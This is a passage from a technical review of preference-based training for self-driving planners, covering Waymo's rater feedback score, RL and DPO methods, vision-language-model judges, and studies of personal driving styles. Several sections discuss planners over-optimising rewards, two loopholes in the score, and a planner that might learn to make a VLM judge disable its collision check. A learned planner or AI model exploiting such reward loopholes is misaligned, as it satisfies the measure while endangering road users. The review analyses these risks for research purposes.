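Xu and colleagues argue that distance from the recorded path is a poor measure for these scenes because they often allow several good responses. Across 19 leaderboard submissions, they found that distance error was only mildly related to RFS. A planner called WayNet had one of the smaller distance errors but a much lower RFS than most others, while HMVLM had a larger error than many and ranked near the top on RFS.

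Waymo's researchers also object to collision-based scores such as NAVSIM's. A program can check for collisions only if someone has annotated where every object is and where it goes next, which is impractical for a flock of birds. Such scores also penalise a car for leaving the road even when it does so to avoid a crash. A human rater can make sense of both situations. This is a good argument for using raters in unusual scenes, but it does not justify deducting a fixed number of points for a collision with an ordinary car, which a program can easily detect, instead of disqualifying the plan.

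To test the score, Xu and colleagues trained several versions of a simple planner based on Google's Gemini model. RFS rose from 7.14 to 7.22 when they added training on the rare scenes, to 7.30 with more cameras and to 7.39 when the planner could draw several samples. The score rose as expected, since all three changes should improve a planner, but this does not show that the trajectories became safer.

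The supplement to the conference version, *WOD-E2E* (2026), provides more direct evidence. Waymo's researchers made a simulated car follow the rated trajectories while other road users reacted, and measured collisions, road departures and progress. RFS and these measures agreed on the best trajectory 82% of the time, compared with 51% for distance error. They conclude that RFS is a reliable proxy for closed-loop safety.

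That conclusion is too strong. The simulated car followed trajectories that people had scored directly, so the experiment tested the ratings but not the trust regions or the floor, which determine an actual planner's score. The car also never replanned. Finally, the experiment used rule-based measures as its standard, and Waymo considers such measures unreliable in these scenes.

### Poutine and AutoVLA

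Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) used RFS as a reward to train Poutine, which came first in Waymo's 2025 challenge. Poutine is a three-billion-parameter vision-language model (VLM), a network that takes images and text and answers in text. It writes its planned positions as numbers. Rowe and colleagues first trained it to imitate 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of Waymo's rare scenes, with captions from a larger VLM explaining why the car drove as it did.

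Rowe and colleagues then applied GRPO to the 479 rated validation frames. The planner produced eight trajectories for each frame, and each trajectory's reward was its RFS plus a term for correct formatting. Training took 12 hours on four graphics processors and raised the score on the hidden test from 7.91 to 7.99. In a separate run, they trained on 416 of the frames, and the score also improved on the other 63.

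The 0.08 improvement from reinforcement learning is smaller than the gain from including either the Japanese driving or the captions in the earlier training. Before reinforcement learning, the planner scored 8.12 on the validation scenes, compared with 7.95 without the Japanese driving and 7.94 without the captions.

AutoVLA, another VLM-based planner, also used GRPO, but with a reward based on distance error. It scored 7.557 on the hidden test. Xu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning helped Poutine more because Poutine's reward matched the test's metric.

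The final scores are weak evidence for this. Before training on any ratings, Poutine was already 0.35 points ahead of AutoVLA, and the two planners had different training data and captions. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) later retrained AutoVLA on Waymo's data with RFS as the reward in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, and its score on held-out scenes rose only from 6.744 to 6.787. That version started as a weaker planner, but the result suggests that switching the reward to RFS is not enough to produce a large improvement.

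A planner rewarded for RFS can also get worse at something the score does not measure. In *DriveMA*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a planner that first states a decision in words, such as "accelerate" or "turn right", and then outputs a trajectory. Rewarding the trajectory for RFS alone raised the score from 7.893 to 8.009, but the share of trajectories that matched the stated decision fell from 91.3% to 88.5%. With an added reward for consistency between decision and trajectory, the share rose to 98.8% and RFS rose further, to 8.052.

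### Eight intents instead of one manoeuvre

Lu and colleagues investigated why reinforcement learning on RFS often achieves so little. Their method, DIAL (Driving-Intent-Amplified Reinforcement Learning), starts from MindVLA-U1, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that takes images and instructions and outputs actions. The model's last stage turns random noise into a trajectory, so different noise should give different trajectories.

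In practice, the trajectories are nearly identical because each training scene contains only one recorded drive. This leaves GRPO little to learn from, as Yang and colleagues noted of driving policies in general.

Lu and colleagues measured this by drawing many samples per scene and using the human ratings to pick the best one. No planner could do that on the road, but it shows how good the samples available to reinforcement learning are. Even with 128 samples, four earlier planners, including AutoVLA, scored below 8.13, the score of the recorded drives.

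DIAL gives the planner one of eight driving intents as an input: cruise, change lane left or right, turn left or right, make a U-turn, accelerate, or decelerate. During imitation learning, hand-written rules infer the intent from the shape of the recorded trajectory. Some training examples lack the intent, so the planner learns to drive both with and without it. To generate a trajectory, the planner makes one prediction with the intent and one without, then combines them to strengthen the intent's effect. This technique, called classifier-free guidance, is common in image generators.

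With samples from all eight intents, the best of 128 trajectories scored 9.14, and about eight samples were enough to outscore the recorded drives. Even before any reinforcement learning, then, the planner could produce much better trajectories than it normally chose.

DIAL uses reinforcement learning to teach the planner to choose better trajectories. For each scene, it generates two trajectories for each of eight intents, puts all 16 in one group and calculates GRPO advantages across the group. The planner can therefore learn that a good lane change scores higher than a mediocre stop. After training, a classifier uses the camera images to pick one intent, and the planner outputs one trajectory.

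Lu and colleagues trained on 338 rated scenes and tested on 100 others. RFS on the held-out scenes rose from 7.696 to 8.211, although the paper's abstract gives the starting value as 7.681. The share of plans inside a trust region rose from 54.7% to 68.0%. The researchers also trained versions in which all 16 samples for a scene had the same intent:

| Intent of the 16 samples | Highest held-out RFS |
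|---|---|
| All eight intents, two samples each | 8.211 |
| One at random | 7.992 |
| The classifier's choice | 7.864 |
| The recorded drive's intent | 7.783 |
| The top-rated trajectory's intent | 7.728 |

Using the intent of the top-rated trajectory gave the worst result, even though that intent came from the raters' scores. The planner presumably gained little from 16 versions of the right manoeuvre because it never saw a wrong one score lower. With the classifier's choice, the score on the training scenes kept rising to 8.156 while the score on the held-out scenes fell, which is over-optimisation. All the single-intent versions declined after their peak, and DIAL also declined, but only modestly.

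Using more than two samples per intent did not raise the peak score, which was 7.962 with one sample, 8.211 with two, 8.094 with three and 8.033 with four. Training was most stable with one sample, and the score peaked earlier with more samples.

DIAL lost some of the variety it started with. Trajectories for different intents were on average 6.43 m apart before reinforcement learning and 4.17 m apart afterwards. But their scores became more spread out, so the planner seems to have dropped some differences that raters would not care about. With one random intent per scene, the distance shrank to 2.40 m.

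The headline result is probably too optimistic, because Lu and colleagues chose the checkpoint that scored highest on the same 100 scenes they used to report the result. The comparison with other planners also favours DIAL, because the retrained versions of those planners started from lower scores. There is also evidence that DIAL memorised some of its training scenes. Its score on all 438 scenes rose from 7.369 to 8.631. If that is a simple average over scenes, the score on the 338 training scenes rose by about 1.5 points, nearly three times the gain on the 100 held-out scenes.

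### Two loopholes in the score

Lu and colleagues identified two ways a planner could exploit RFS as a reward. One is that RFS checks the trajectory only at 3 and 5 seconds, so a plan could swerve or jump between these moments and still get full marks. DIAL's training reward therefore checks the position at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 seconds.

The other loophole is the maximum over three rated trajectories. In each training scene, the planner can earn a high reward by matching whichever highly rated trajectory is easiest to reach, and it may learn those particular shapes instead of a general sense of what raters like. DIAL replaces the maximum with a weighted sum. If y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the three ratings, and d₁, d₂ and d₃ measure how well the plan matches each trajectory, from 1 inside the trust region down towards 0, the reward at each moment is

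reward = w₁y₁d₁ + w₂y₂d₂ + w₃y₃d₃

where each weight w is exp(τy) for that trajectory, divided by the sum of exp(τy) over all three. The weights depend only on the ratings, so the planner cannot change them by moving closer to one trajectory. The setting τ controls how much the best rating dominates.

For example, with ratings of 9, 6 and 3 and a τ of 0.3, the value in DIAL's main version, the weights are 0.64, 0.26 and 0.11. A plan that matches only the 9-point trajectory gets a reward of 5.7, and one that matches only the 6-point trajectory gets 1.6. The standard score would give the two plans 9 and 6, so the new reward separates them more clearly.

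However, rewarding the weighted sum pulls the planner slightly towards mediocre trajectories when they are close to good ones. A plan within the trust regions of both the 9-point and the 6-point trajectory earns 7.3, which is more than a plan that matches only the best trajectory earns. With τ at 1, the effect nearly disappears, since the two plans earn 8.8 and 8.6.

Lu and colleagues trained DIAL with several versions of the reward and tested all of them with standard RFS:

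| How the reward combines ratings | Moments checked | Highest held-out RFS |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 3 and 5 s | 7.990 |
| Maximum | Every second | 7.965 |
| Weighted sum, τ = 1 | 3 and 5 s | 8.147 |
| Weighted sum, τ = 1 | Every second | 8.130 |
| Weighted sum, τ = 0.5 | Every second | 8.097 |
| Weighted sum, τ = 0.3 | Every second | 8.211 |
| Plain average | Every second | 7.834 |

The weighted sum improved the result by about 0.16. For actual use, Lu and colleagues recommend the version with τ at 1 and a check every second, because its score held up better towards the end of training.

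Checking every second made no visible difference, but this test could not have shown one, because standard RFS ignores motion between 3 and 5 seconds. A planner that stopped swerving there would not score higher. Lu and colleagues do not report a separate measurement of that interval, so we can't tell whether the planner had been swerving there or whether the change stopped it. Neither change addresses the floor of 4 or the generous lengthwise tolerance.

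### Results on the hidden test

Waymo has published ratings for only 479 scenes, and many developers use the same ones for training and testing. *VFlash* (2026) takes its reward from them and also uses them to select the final version of the planner. Scores on these scenes then say little about how well a planner handles new ones. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) and *SWIFT* (2026) list results on both sets of scenes, including two planners before and after reinforcement learning:

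| Planner | Published ratings | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Drive-1.0, before | 7.95 | 7.78 |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0, after | 8.45 | 7.91 |
| SimWAM, before | 7.99 | 7.77 |
| SimWAM, after | 8.29 | 7.84 |

In both cases, only about a quarter of the improvement carried over to the hidden test. Qwen-Drive seems to have memorised its training scenes. Its distance error over five seconds fell from 2.31 m to 1.27 m on those scenes but barely changed on the hidden test, going from 2.65 m to 2.67 m. Its developers call the hidden test more informative. DIAL's score of 8.211 comes from scenes with published ratings, so it should not be ranked with hidden-test scores.

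In autumn 2026, the highest published score on the hidden test was 8.135. Seo and Joa (2026) achieved it in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* with Alpamayo 1.5, a VLA that writes out its reasoning before it plans. Because that reasoning is sometimes wrong, they left the VLA unchanged and used 120 rated frames to train a small controller that decides how strongly the reasoning should influence each of the ten steps that generate the trajectory. On the other 358 rated frames, the controller raised RFS from 8.236 to 8.303, so most of the high score came from the VLA itself.

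*GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 8.110 without reinforcement learning. Its planner proposes 64 trajectories, looks again at the parts of the camera images that each one passes through, and outputs the one a scoring network ranks highest. The scoring network learned to predict RFS, so it works like a reward model, except that it selects trajectories instead of changing the policy that generates them. Sun and colleagues, however, describe their method as pure imitation learning without a reward model.

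The table compares these planners with some earlier ones. *RAP* (2025) led the leaderboard in September 2025.

| Planner | Hidden-test RFS | Training on Waymo's data |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 with controller | 8.135 | Controller trained on RFS |
| GGDriver | 8.110 | Imitation, with a scorer trained on RFS |
| DriveMA | 8.079 | Reinforcement learning on RFS |
| RAP | 8.043 | Fine-tuning with the RFS scorer |
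| SWIFT | 8.005 | Imitation |
| Poutine | 7.986 | Reinforcement learning on RFS |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0 | 7.91 | Reinforcement learning on RFS |
| AutoVLA | 7.557 | Reinforcement learning on distance error |

Training on the ratings clearly improves scores on new scenes, but not by much. Reinforcement learning raised Poutine's score by 0.08, Qwen-Drive's by 0.13 and that of the smaller version of DriveMA by 0.17. SWIFT, which did not use reinforcement learning, scored higher than Poutine. Teams could over-optimise for the hidden test too, since each may submit six times every 30 days, about 70 times a year, and keep its best result.

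The leaderboard ranks planners by RFS and breaks ties by distance error, so it does not show how many plans would have ended in a collision. Closed-loop results for the same planners are mixed. GGDriver and SWIFT both score 94.2 on NAVSIM. GGDriver has the higher RFS, but its driving score on Bench2Drive is 72.18, against 80.30 for SWIFT. Two planners are too few to establish a pattern, particularly as both teams retrained their planners for each benchmark. Seo and Joa reduced at-fault collisions in a closed-loop simulator from 13 to 7 in 300 scenes, but they had trained their controller on distance from the recorded drive, so their result does not show that a higher RFS makes a planner safer.

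### Why the recorded drive scores only 8.13

Rowe and colleagues found that the recorded drives score 8.13 on the validation scenes, losing almost a third of the available points on a scale that effectively runs from 4 to 10. According to Xu and colleagues, the recordings mix human driving with driving by Waymo's own system, so 8.13 is not a human score. Lu and colleagues nevertheless treat it as the level of a human driver and present DIAL's best-of-128 result as the first to surpass it.

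Part of the loss may have come from the planner learning, through the ratings, to avoid mistakes the recorded car made. Raters could have found, for example, that the car braked too late or waited too long.

The rest may come from how the score works. Raters scored three trajectories from a motion-prediction model, and the recorded drive may not resemble any of them. Suppose six cars all drove perfectly, but only five of the recorded drives matched a 9-point trajectory and the sixth matched none. The average would be 8.17, close to the actual figure. A planner trained on RFS would learn to avoid the sixth drive only because raters hadn't scored a similar trajectory.

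The leading planner's score of 8.135 also doesn't show that it drives as well as the recorded car, because the recorded car was scored on different scenes. The hidden test used for the planner seems to be harder. Before training on either set, Poutine scored 8.12 on the validation scenes and 7.91 on the hidden test, which includes cities that do not appear in the other data. The recorded drives might score lower there too. In addition, the recorded car drove through its scene, whereas the planner only proposed a trajectory.

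Waymo could find out how much of the loss is real by asking raters to score the recorded trajectories directly. If the raters gave these trajectories an average of 9 points or more, most of the loss would come from the trust regions and the choice of candidates, and planners trained on RFS would be learning to fit those in addition to the raters' preferences.

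## Preference labels made by rules and by vision-language models

Waymo has published expert ratings for 479 scenes, whereas NAVSIM's training set has about 103,000 scenes. People would take too long to make comparisons at that scale. *Gen-Drive* (Huang, Weng and colleagues, 2024) used 250,000 comparisons to train one reward model. One person would need about 17 working weeks to make that many, at the 9.8 seconds per pair that Tian and Goel measured for scenes with 20 road users.

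Most recent driving work therefore replaces the rater with a program. Some developers use rules that check each trajectory for collisions, road departures and progress. Others show a vision-language model (VLM) pictures of the scene and prompt it to choose the better trajectory. Rules measure distances precisely and always give the same answer, but they need annotated positions for every road user and lane, and they don't adapt to circumstances. A VLM can take roadworks or a police officer's signals into account, but it is much worse than rules at judging small distances, such as whether a car clears a parked van by 20 cm.

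### Ranking by similarity and safety

In *DriveDPO*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) combined a rule-based score with similarity to the human driver. Their planner chooses among 8,192 fixed trajectories, which they obtained by grouping recorded human drives.

Ranking trajectories only by their similarity to the human driver's can place a crash above a safe stop. Suppose a van has stopped ahead and the human driver halts 3 m behind it. Trajectory A ends 4 m further on than the human's and hits the van. Trajectory B ends 5 m short of the human's, leaving a gap of 8 m. A ranks above B because it is closer to the human's trajectory.

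DriveDPO gives each trajectory a target probability proportional to

exp(−d)^0.1 × PDM score

where d is its distance from the human's trajectory and the PDM score is NAVSIM's. If d is 4 for A and 5 for B, similarity alone would make A 2.7 times as likely as B. In the combined target, A has a probability of zero because its collision makes the PDM score zero. Similarity has little influence otherwise. A trajectory with a PDM score of 0.8 is as likely as one with 0.9 only if its distance is about 1.2 smaller.

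Shang and colleagues first trained the planner to match these targets, and it scored 88.8 on NAVSIM. It scored 82.5 when similarity was the only target and 87.2 when rules were the only target. The planner trained only on rules made the most progress but collided more often, which they attribute to aggressive driving that ignores what the human intended.

They then applied DPO. For each scene, they sampled 1,024 trajectories from the planner and used the one with the highest combined score as the preferred trajectory. The rejected trajectory was the one closest to the human's among those with a PDM score below 0.3. In the example, this would pair B with A, so the planner learns from the kind of mistake that imitation encourages. DPO raised the score to 90.0, compared with 89.3 when the rejected trajectory was the one with the lowest combined score.

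The final test applies the same PDM score that produced the labels to different scenes. It shows that the planner learned what the rules reward, but can't reveal dangers the rules leave out. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not capture every risk.

### 90.0 on NAVSIM, 30.6% on Bench2Drive

Shang and colleagues also trained a version of the planner on Bench2Drive's data. It completed 30.62% of the 220 routes without an infraction, against 30.00% for an earlier planner called TCP, a difference of about one route. They tested only the finished planner there, so the effect of DPO in closed loop is unknown.

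The two figures are not on the same scale, because NAVSIM gives partial credit and Bench2Drive's success rate does not.

Other planners have a much smaller gap between their NAVSIM and Bench2Drive results. In the results that Wang and colleagues collected, Hydra-NeXt scores 88.6 on NAVSIM, slightly less than DriveDPO, but completes 50% of the Bench2Drive routes without an infraction. SparseDriveV2 scores 92.0 and completes 70%. Across eight planners, NAVSIM's progress component had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the Bench2Drive driving score, while its collision component had a correlation of only 0.45. DriveDPO's preference stage improved the collision component but raised progress only from 84.0 to 84.3. This is at best a partial explanation of DriveDPO's larger gap, because the correlations come from only eight planners, whose collision scores were all close to the maximum.

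NAVSIM itself has little room left for improvement. *CLOVER* (2026) reports a score of 94.5, almost the same as the human drivers' 94.8.

### GPT-4o as the judge

Gen-Drive was an early attempt to use a VLM's judgements for driving. Its policy generates a joint future for the self-driving car and the road users around it. For each of 5,000 scenes, Huang and colleagues generated 32 varied futures and compared them in 50 pairs. A program first checked each pair for collisions and road departures. If that didn't settle the comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the better future.

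GPT-4o received an image from the front camera and a bird's-eye drawing of each future, with the car's plan in green and the other road users' predicted paths in orange. It also received the positions, headings and speeds along each plan as numbers. It had to consider traffic rules and interactions with others, then answer that A was better, B was better or both were equally good. It had to give this answer before justifying it, and because a language model writes text in order, the justification could not improve the choice.

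In the published example, GPT-4o picked the plan with more curvature and larger speed changes, and described it as more responsive to dense traffic. A plan with a needless swerve would also have those features. Huang and colleagues do not report how many pairs GPT-4o labeled or how often people agreed with its choices.

They trained a reward model on the pairs and used it to fine-tune the policy by reinforcement learning. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on the PDM score. They ran the test in closed loop on nuPlan, with other road users replaying their recorded movements.

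| Policy | Overall score | Collision score | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.8260 | 0.9160 | 0.8435 |
| Fine-tuned on the PDM score | 0.8550 | 0.9455 | 0.8655 |
| Fine-tuned on the learned reward | 0.8633 | 0.9414 | 0.9012 |

The learned reward gave the better overall score because the car made more progress. It did not make the car safer than the rules did.

Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy also over-optimised the learned reward. They tested this by generating 16 futures at a time and letting the reward model pick one. The score was 0.8512 without fine-tuning, 0.8441 after 500 steps, 0.8753 after 1,000 and 0.8123 after 2,000, which is worse than with no fine-tuning. The dip at 500 steps shows that the measurements are noisy, and the best score probably overstates the method's benefit because they chose the number of steps using the same test.

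### Gemini as the judge

*VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the labeler, without any training on driving preferences. A motion model produces 12 trajectories for the self-driving car, and Gemini picks one. DPO then trains the motion model on 11 pairs, each made up of the chosen trajectory and one of the rejected ones. As in TrafficRLHF, the rejected trajectories are not ranked against each other.

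Gemini sees more than GPT-4o did in Gen-Drive. Three front cameras provide a panorama of the current moment and of four earlier moments, one second apart. Twelve bird's-eye drawings show the candidate trajectories, and a line of text gives the car's speed and route. The prompt leads through seven steps:

1. Describe the scene.
2. List the critical objects and where they are.
3. Explain how they relate to other objects.
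4. Predict what the moving ones will do.
5. Identify risks to the car.
6. Recommend a manoeuvre.
7. Choose a trajectory by its image number.

Here the reasoning comes before the choice and can influence it.

Xu and colleagues evaluated Gemini's picks with Waymo's rater feedback score (RFS). The picks scored 7.297, less than 1% above the 7.228 for the motion model's most likely trajectories. Their distance from the trajectory that raters liked best was 7.8% smaller. Xu and colleagues attribute the small gain in RFS to its trust regions, inside which a closer match does not raise the score. But taking the central one of the 12 trajectories gave 7.292, almost the same as Gemini's picks. They give no direct rate of agreement between Gemini and the raters, so the claim that Gemini is a high-quality substitute for human preference has little support.

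The trained model improved more than these picks would suggest:

| Training after the original imitation | RFS | Distance from best-rated trajectory (m) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.293 | 3.112 |
| DPO on Gemini's picks | 7.443 | 3.790 |
| Imitating the best-rated trajectory | 7.845 | 3.075 |
| Imitating it, plus DPO on human ratings | 8.014 | 2.669 |
| Imitating it, plus DPO on Gemini's picks | 8.164 | 2.876 |

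Nearly two thirds of the improvement in RFS came from imitating trajectories that people had rated highly. Gemini's picks alone helped much less and moved the model further from the best-rated trajectory.

Combined with imitation, Gemini's picks gave a higher RFS than human ratings, but also a larger distance. Xu and colleagues suggest that Gemini provides more varied examples of what to avoid. The comparison does not show that Gemini's individual judgements were better, because the human ratings yielded only three pairs per scene, against 11 from Gemini. Xu and colleagues also did not measure collisions or test the model in closed loop.

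### Comparing automated judges with people

In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) tested judges on scenes where they expected NAVSIM's rules to fail. Version 2 of NAVSIM marks a car down if it stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds. A driver who moves over to pass a stopped vehicle breaks this rule for a good reason. The rules also reward progress, even where a careful driver would slow down.

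The dataset has 5,730 pairs, each with the human driver's trajectory and an alternative that does better or worse on lane keeping or progress. One of the researchers labelled all 1,166 test pairs and discarded unclear cases. For most training pairs, no human compared the two trajectories. Where lane keeping conflicted with progress, Song and colleagues assumed that the human trajectory was better, and GPT-5 labelled the rest. They then trained a seven-billion-parameter VLM, also called DriveCritic, to pick the better trajectory.

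*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) later removed ambiguous pairs from the test set, leaving 862. The table shows how often each judge matched the human label. Each pair includes the human driver's own trajectory, and the third row shows how often a judge that always picked it would match the label.

| Judge | 1,166 pairs | 862 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM version 2 score | 41.4% | 56.5% |
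| GPT-5, untrained for the task | 55.2% | – |
| Always the human driver's trajectory | 78.2% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3.1, untrained for the task | – | 55.5% |
| DriveCritic | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| DriveJudge | – | 82.8% |

The rule-based score did worse than chance on the full set, but Song and colleagues had selected scenes where it was likely to be wrong, so this result doesn't measure its accuracy in ordinary traffic. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, which were not trained for the task, did only slightly better than chance. That result is more worrying for methods like Gen-Drive and VL-DPO, which also use general VLMs without training them for the task, although newer models may do better.

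Detailed instructions helped GPT-5 a great deal. When Song and colleagues gave it instructions distilled from their labelling guideline, it matched 82% of the test labels for pairs that differed only in progress. They had refined the guideline while labelling the test set, so GPT-5 may be less accurate on new scenes.

DriveCritic's 76.0% accuracy did not even match the simple strategy of always picking the human driver's trajectory on the full test set. A judge can't normally use that strategy, because it isn't told which trajectory is the human's. But many of DriveCritic's training labels were based on the assumption that the human's was better, so it may have learned to recognise human-looking motion instead of weighing the circumstances. It also changed its choice in 18% of pairs when Song and colleagues swapped the order of the two trajectories. Given its accuracy in each order, it was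 therefore right both times for only about 67% of pairs. Song and colleagues did not train a planner on its judgements.

DriveJudge combines rules with a vision-language model (VLM). The VLM selects the rules that apply to a scene, and a program calculates the score from those rules. In one example, a car enters the opposite lane to pass roadworks. NAVSIM's score penalises this heavily, but DriveJudge gives the manoeuvre the maximum score.

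Sun and colleagues trained the vision-language model partly on 33,577 two-second stretches of human driving that annotators had labelled reasonable or unreasonable. DriveJudge beat the always-human strategy by 12 percentage points on the reduced test set. This is the best evidence so far that an automated judge can take context into account.

Sun and colleagues propose DriveJudge as a training reward but have not yet tested it as one. The VLM can switch off any of the seven rules, including the collision check. A planner trained on the score could learn to produce situations in which the VLM mistakenly does so. Developers could avoid this by always keeping the collision check on.

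### DriveReward and its effect on planners

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DriveReward*, built a larger dataset without human preference labels. It has 200,000 samples, although the appendix gives 300,000 for training. A separate benchmark has 5,000. Many of the trajectories are deliberately bad, because recorded driving contains few failures. Rules calculate NAVSIM's measures and check whether the car follows the route. Qwen3.5, a VLM, judges whether the car runs a red light or crosses a solid line, using the camera image with the trajectory and any collision points drawn on it by a program.

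Chen and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter reward model to predict all these labels from the front camera, the car's motion, the route instruction and the trajectory. It predicted collisions correctly in 80.6% of benchmark samples, road departures in 81.2% and legality in 97.6%. These figures measure agreement with the rules and with Qwen3.5, and Chen and colleagues don't report agreement with human judgments. Few trajectories in the data break the law, so a model could score high on legality by labelling every trajectory legal.

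As a reward for reinforcement learning, the model's predictions raised the NAVSIM scores of three planners by 1.2 to 1.6 points. Chen and colleagues also trained a planner on Bench2Drive, which the reward model had never seen:

| Reward | Driving score | Success rate | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| Predicted PDM score | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| PDM score from rules | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
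| Rules, plus predicted route-following and legality | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

The predicted score is useful for scenes that nobody has annotated, but the actual rules worked better. The VLM-based judge helped most with things the rules did not cover, such as red lights, although the table does not separate its effect from that of route-following.

Comfort fell as the driving score rose. Part of the drop may be harmless, since Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly reflects time spent standing still. Harsher braking and steering would also lower the comfort score, and Chen and colleagues do not separate these two causes.

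The reward model was much less useful for choosing among a planner's own proposals. Picking the best of four trajectories in every scene would have raised one planner's NAVSIM score from 90.3 to 93.0, but the reward model's choices raised it only to 90.5. The model had learned to detect bad trajectories, but the four proposals were presumably too similar for it to identify the best one.

### When the chosen trajectory becomes less likely

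Even with perfect labels, DPO can make the chosen trajectory rarer, as the first section showed. Suppose a planner approaching a crossing can stop gently, stop late or drive on. The label prefers the gentle stop to the late one, and no pair mentions driving on. With β at 0.5, two very different policies have the same DPO loss:

| Policy | Gentle stop (chosen) | Late stop (rejected) | Drive on | DPO loss | Loss with added term |
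|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Policy 1 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Policy 2 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.56 |

Both trained policies are five times as likely to make the gentle stop as the late one. But policy 2 drives on 82% of the time, which the DPO loss does not penalize.

Researchers have often seen this in language models. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier papers on it. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives when it happens. A training step makes an answer more likely if it wins comparisons more often than the current policy implies, and less likely if it wins less often. A trajectory that wins 60% of its comparisons therefore becomes less likely if the current policy implies that it should win 80%.

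A network also computes similar trajectories in much the same way, so training it to make one less likely can make the other less likely too. DriveDPO may be prone to this because it rejects trajectories close to the human driver's. It keeps the loss from the first training stage during DPO, which should counteract the effect.

Li, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models via Plackett-Luce Preference Learning with NLL Regularization*, added a term that addresses the problem directly:

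total loss = preference loss + λ × (−ln P_w)

P_w is the new policy's probability of the chosen action, and the added term grows as P_w falls. With λ at 0.1, the losses in the example are 0.42 for policy 1 and 0.56 for policy 2, so training now favours policy 1. P_w can still decline when λ is small, because policy 2 has a lower total loss than the reference policy unless λ exceeds about 0.47.

Li and colleagues tested the term on a vision-language-action model in the CARLA simulator. Each of 51,124 training samples had one safe action from the simulator's expert driver and two or three worse ones. A program generated the worse actions by changing the steering or speed, or by ignoring a signal or pedestrian, and ranked them by risk. The preference loss extends DPO from pairs to rankings.

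| λ | Driving score | Route completion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.87 | 64.0% |
| 0.1 | 58.26 | 65.9% |
| 0.25 | 56.49 | 64.8% |
| 0.5 | 55.85 | 64.2% |
| 1.0 | 53.79 | 62.1% |

The model scored 53.74 before preference training, so setting λ to 1 removed nearly all the benefit. Li and colleagues explain that a large λ outweighs the preferences and turns training back into imitation.

The improvement at 0.1 is weak evidence that the term works for the reason they give. They ran only 12 routes, five times each, and don't report the variation between runs. They state that the chosen action became less likely without the term, but they plot only the training loss, which can fall whether or not the chosen action becomes less likely.

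Li and colleagues say they kept β fixed in this comparison, yet the score of 58.26 is the same as that of their full method, in which β is larger for dangerous scenes. Either varying β did not improve the score or they reused the full method's score. If they reused it, the comparison does not isolate the effect of λ.

This decline is not inevitable in driving. In Tian and Goel's training with preferences from recorded traffic, the preferred rollouts became more likely. Developers can easily check for a decline by plotting the probability of the preferred rollout alongside the loss.

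## Matching an individual's driving style

Most of the labels described so far mark one trajectory as better for everybody, but people disagree about how closely to follow the car ahead or how long to wait for a gap. Some developers therefore train planners to suit a particular person, but they first have to decide whose preferences to use. Someone who drives fast may want a gentler ride as a passenger. Nearby cyclists and drivers also have preferences, but the two personalised planners in this section learned nothing from people outside the car.

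### How people drive and how they want to be driven

Early work on personal driving styles assumed that people want a car to drive as they do. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang et al., 2018) tested this assumption with 15 students. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile course in a simulator, and in a later session rode through parts of it driven in four styles: their own, a more aggressive one, a more defensive one and another participant's. The students did not know that one style was their own, and the researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that nobody would recognise it. A defensiveness score combined measures such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed at junctions.

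On average, the students preferred significantly more defensive driving than their own. The difference was clear in only two of the four tasks, and in one task they preferred, on average, more aggressive driving than their own. Nine of the 15 preferred a different style from their own at least once, but most thought they had chosen their own. Depending on the task, 80% to 93% of the students preferred the style they rated most like their own driving, but 46% to 67% failed to identify their actual style.

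The participants were few and young. The simulator did not move, so they could not feel the hard braking. The statistical test also treated about 60 choices as independent, although they came from only 15 people.

Later studies in moving simulators found similar results. In one of them, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) drove 32 people along a country road in several steering styles. On a ten-point scale, participants rated a passive style 8.40 for comfort, a replay of their own steering 7.06 and a sporty style 5.80. A computer controlled the speed throughout, so these ratings concern only steering.

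In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026), fourteen people drove on a simulated motorway and then adjusted an automated car's settings, including speed and following distance, until they liked how it drove. They chose slower, smoother driving than their own, with longer gaps. Part of the difference may come from the controller. For example, the automated car also stayed closer to the centre of its lane, although participants could not adjust its lane position.

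A recording of how a customer drives is therefore a poor guide to how they want to be driven. Asking them to demonstrate the ride they want may not help either. Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023), in *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics*, asked 42 Mercedes-Benz employees to drive half of a motorway route normally and the other half as they would want an automated car to drive. On a scale from 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive), their normal driving averaged 0.38 and their demonstrations averaged 0.36, a difference that was not significant.

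Surveys have a similar weakness. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* reports that people who trust AI want a car that matches their own driving. Basu and colleagues' participants would probably have agreed, but many of them misjudged how they drove. Comparing rides avoids this problem because a passenger can choose a style without demonstrating or describing it.

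### TrajHF and aggressive driving

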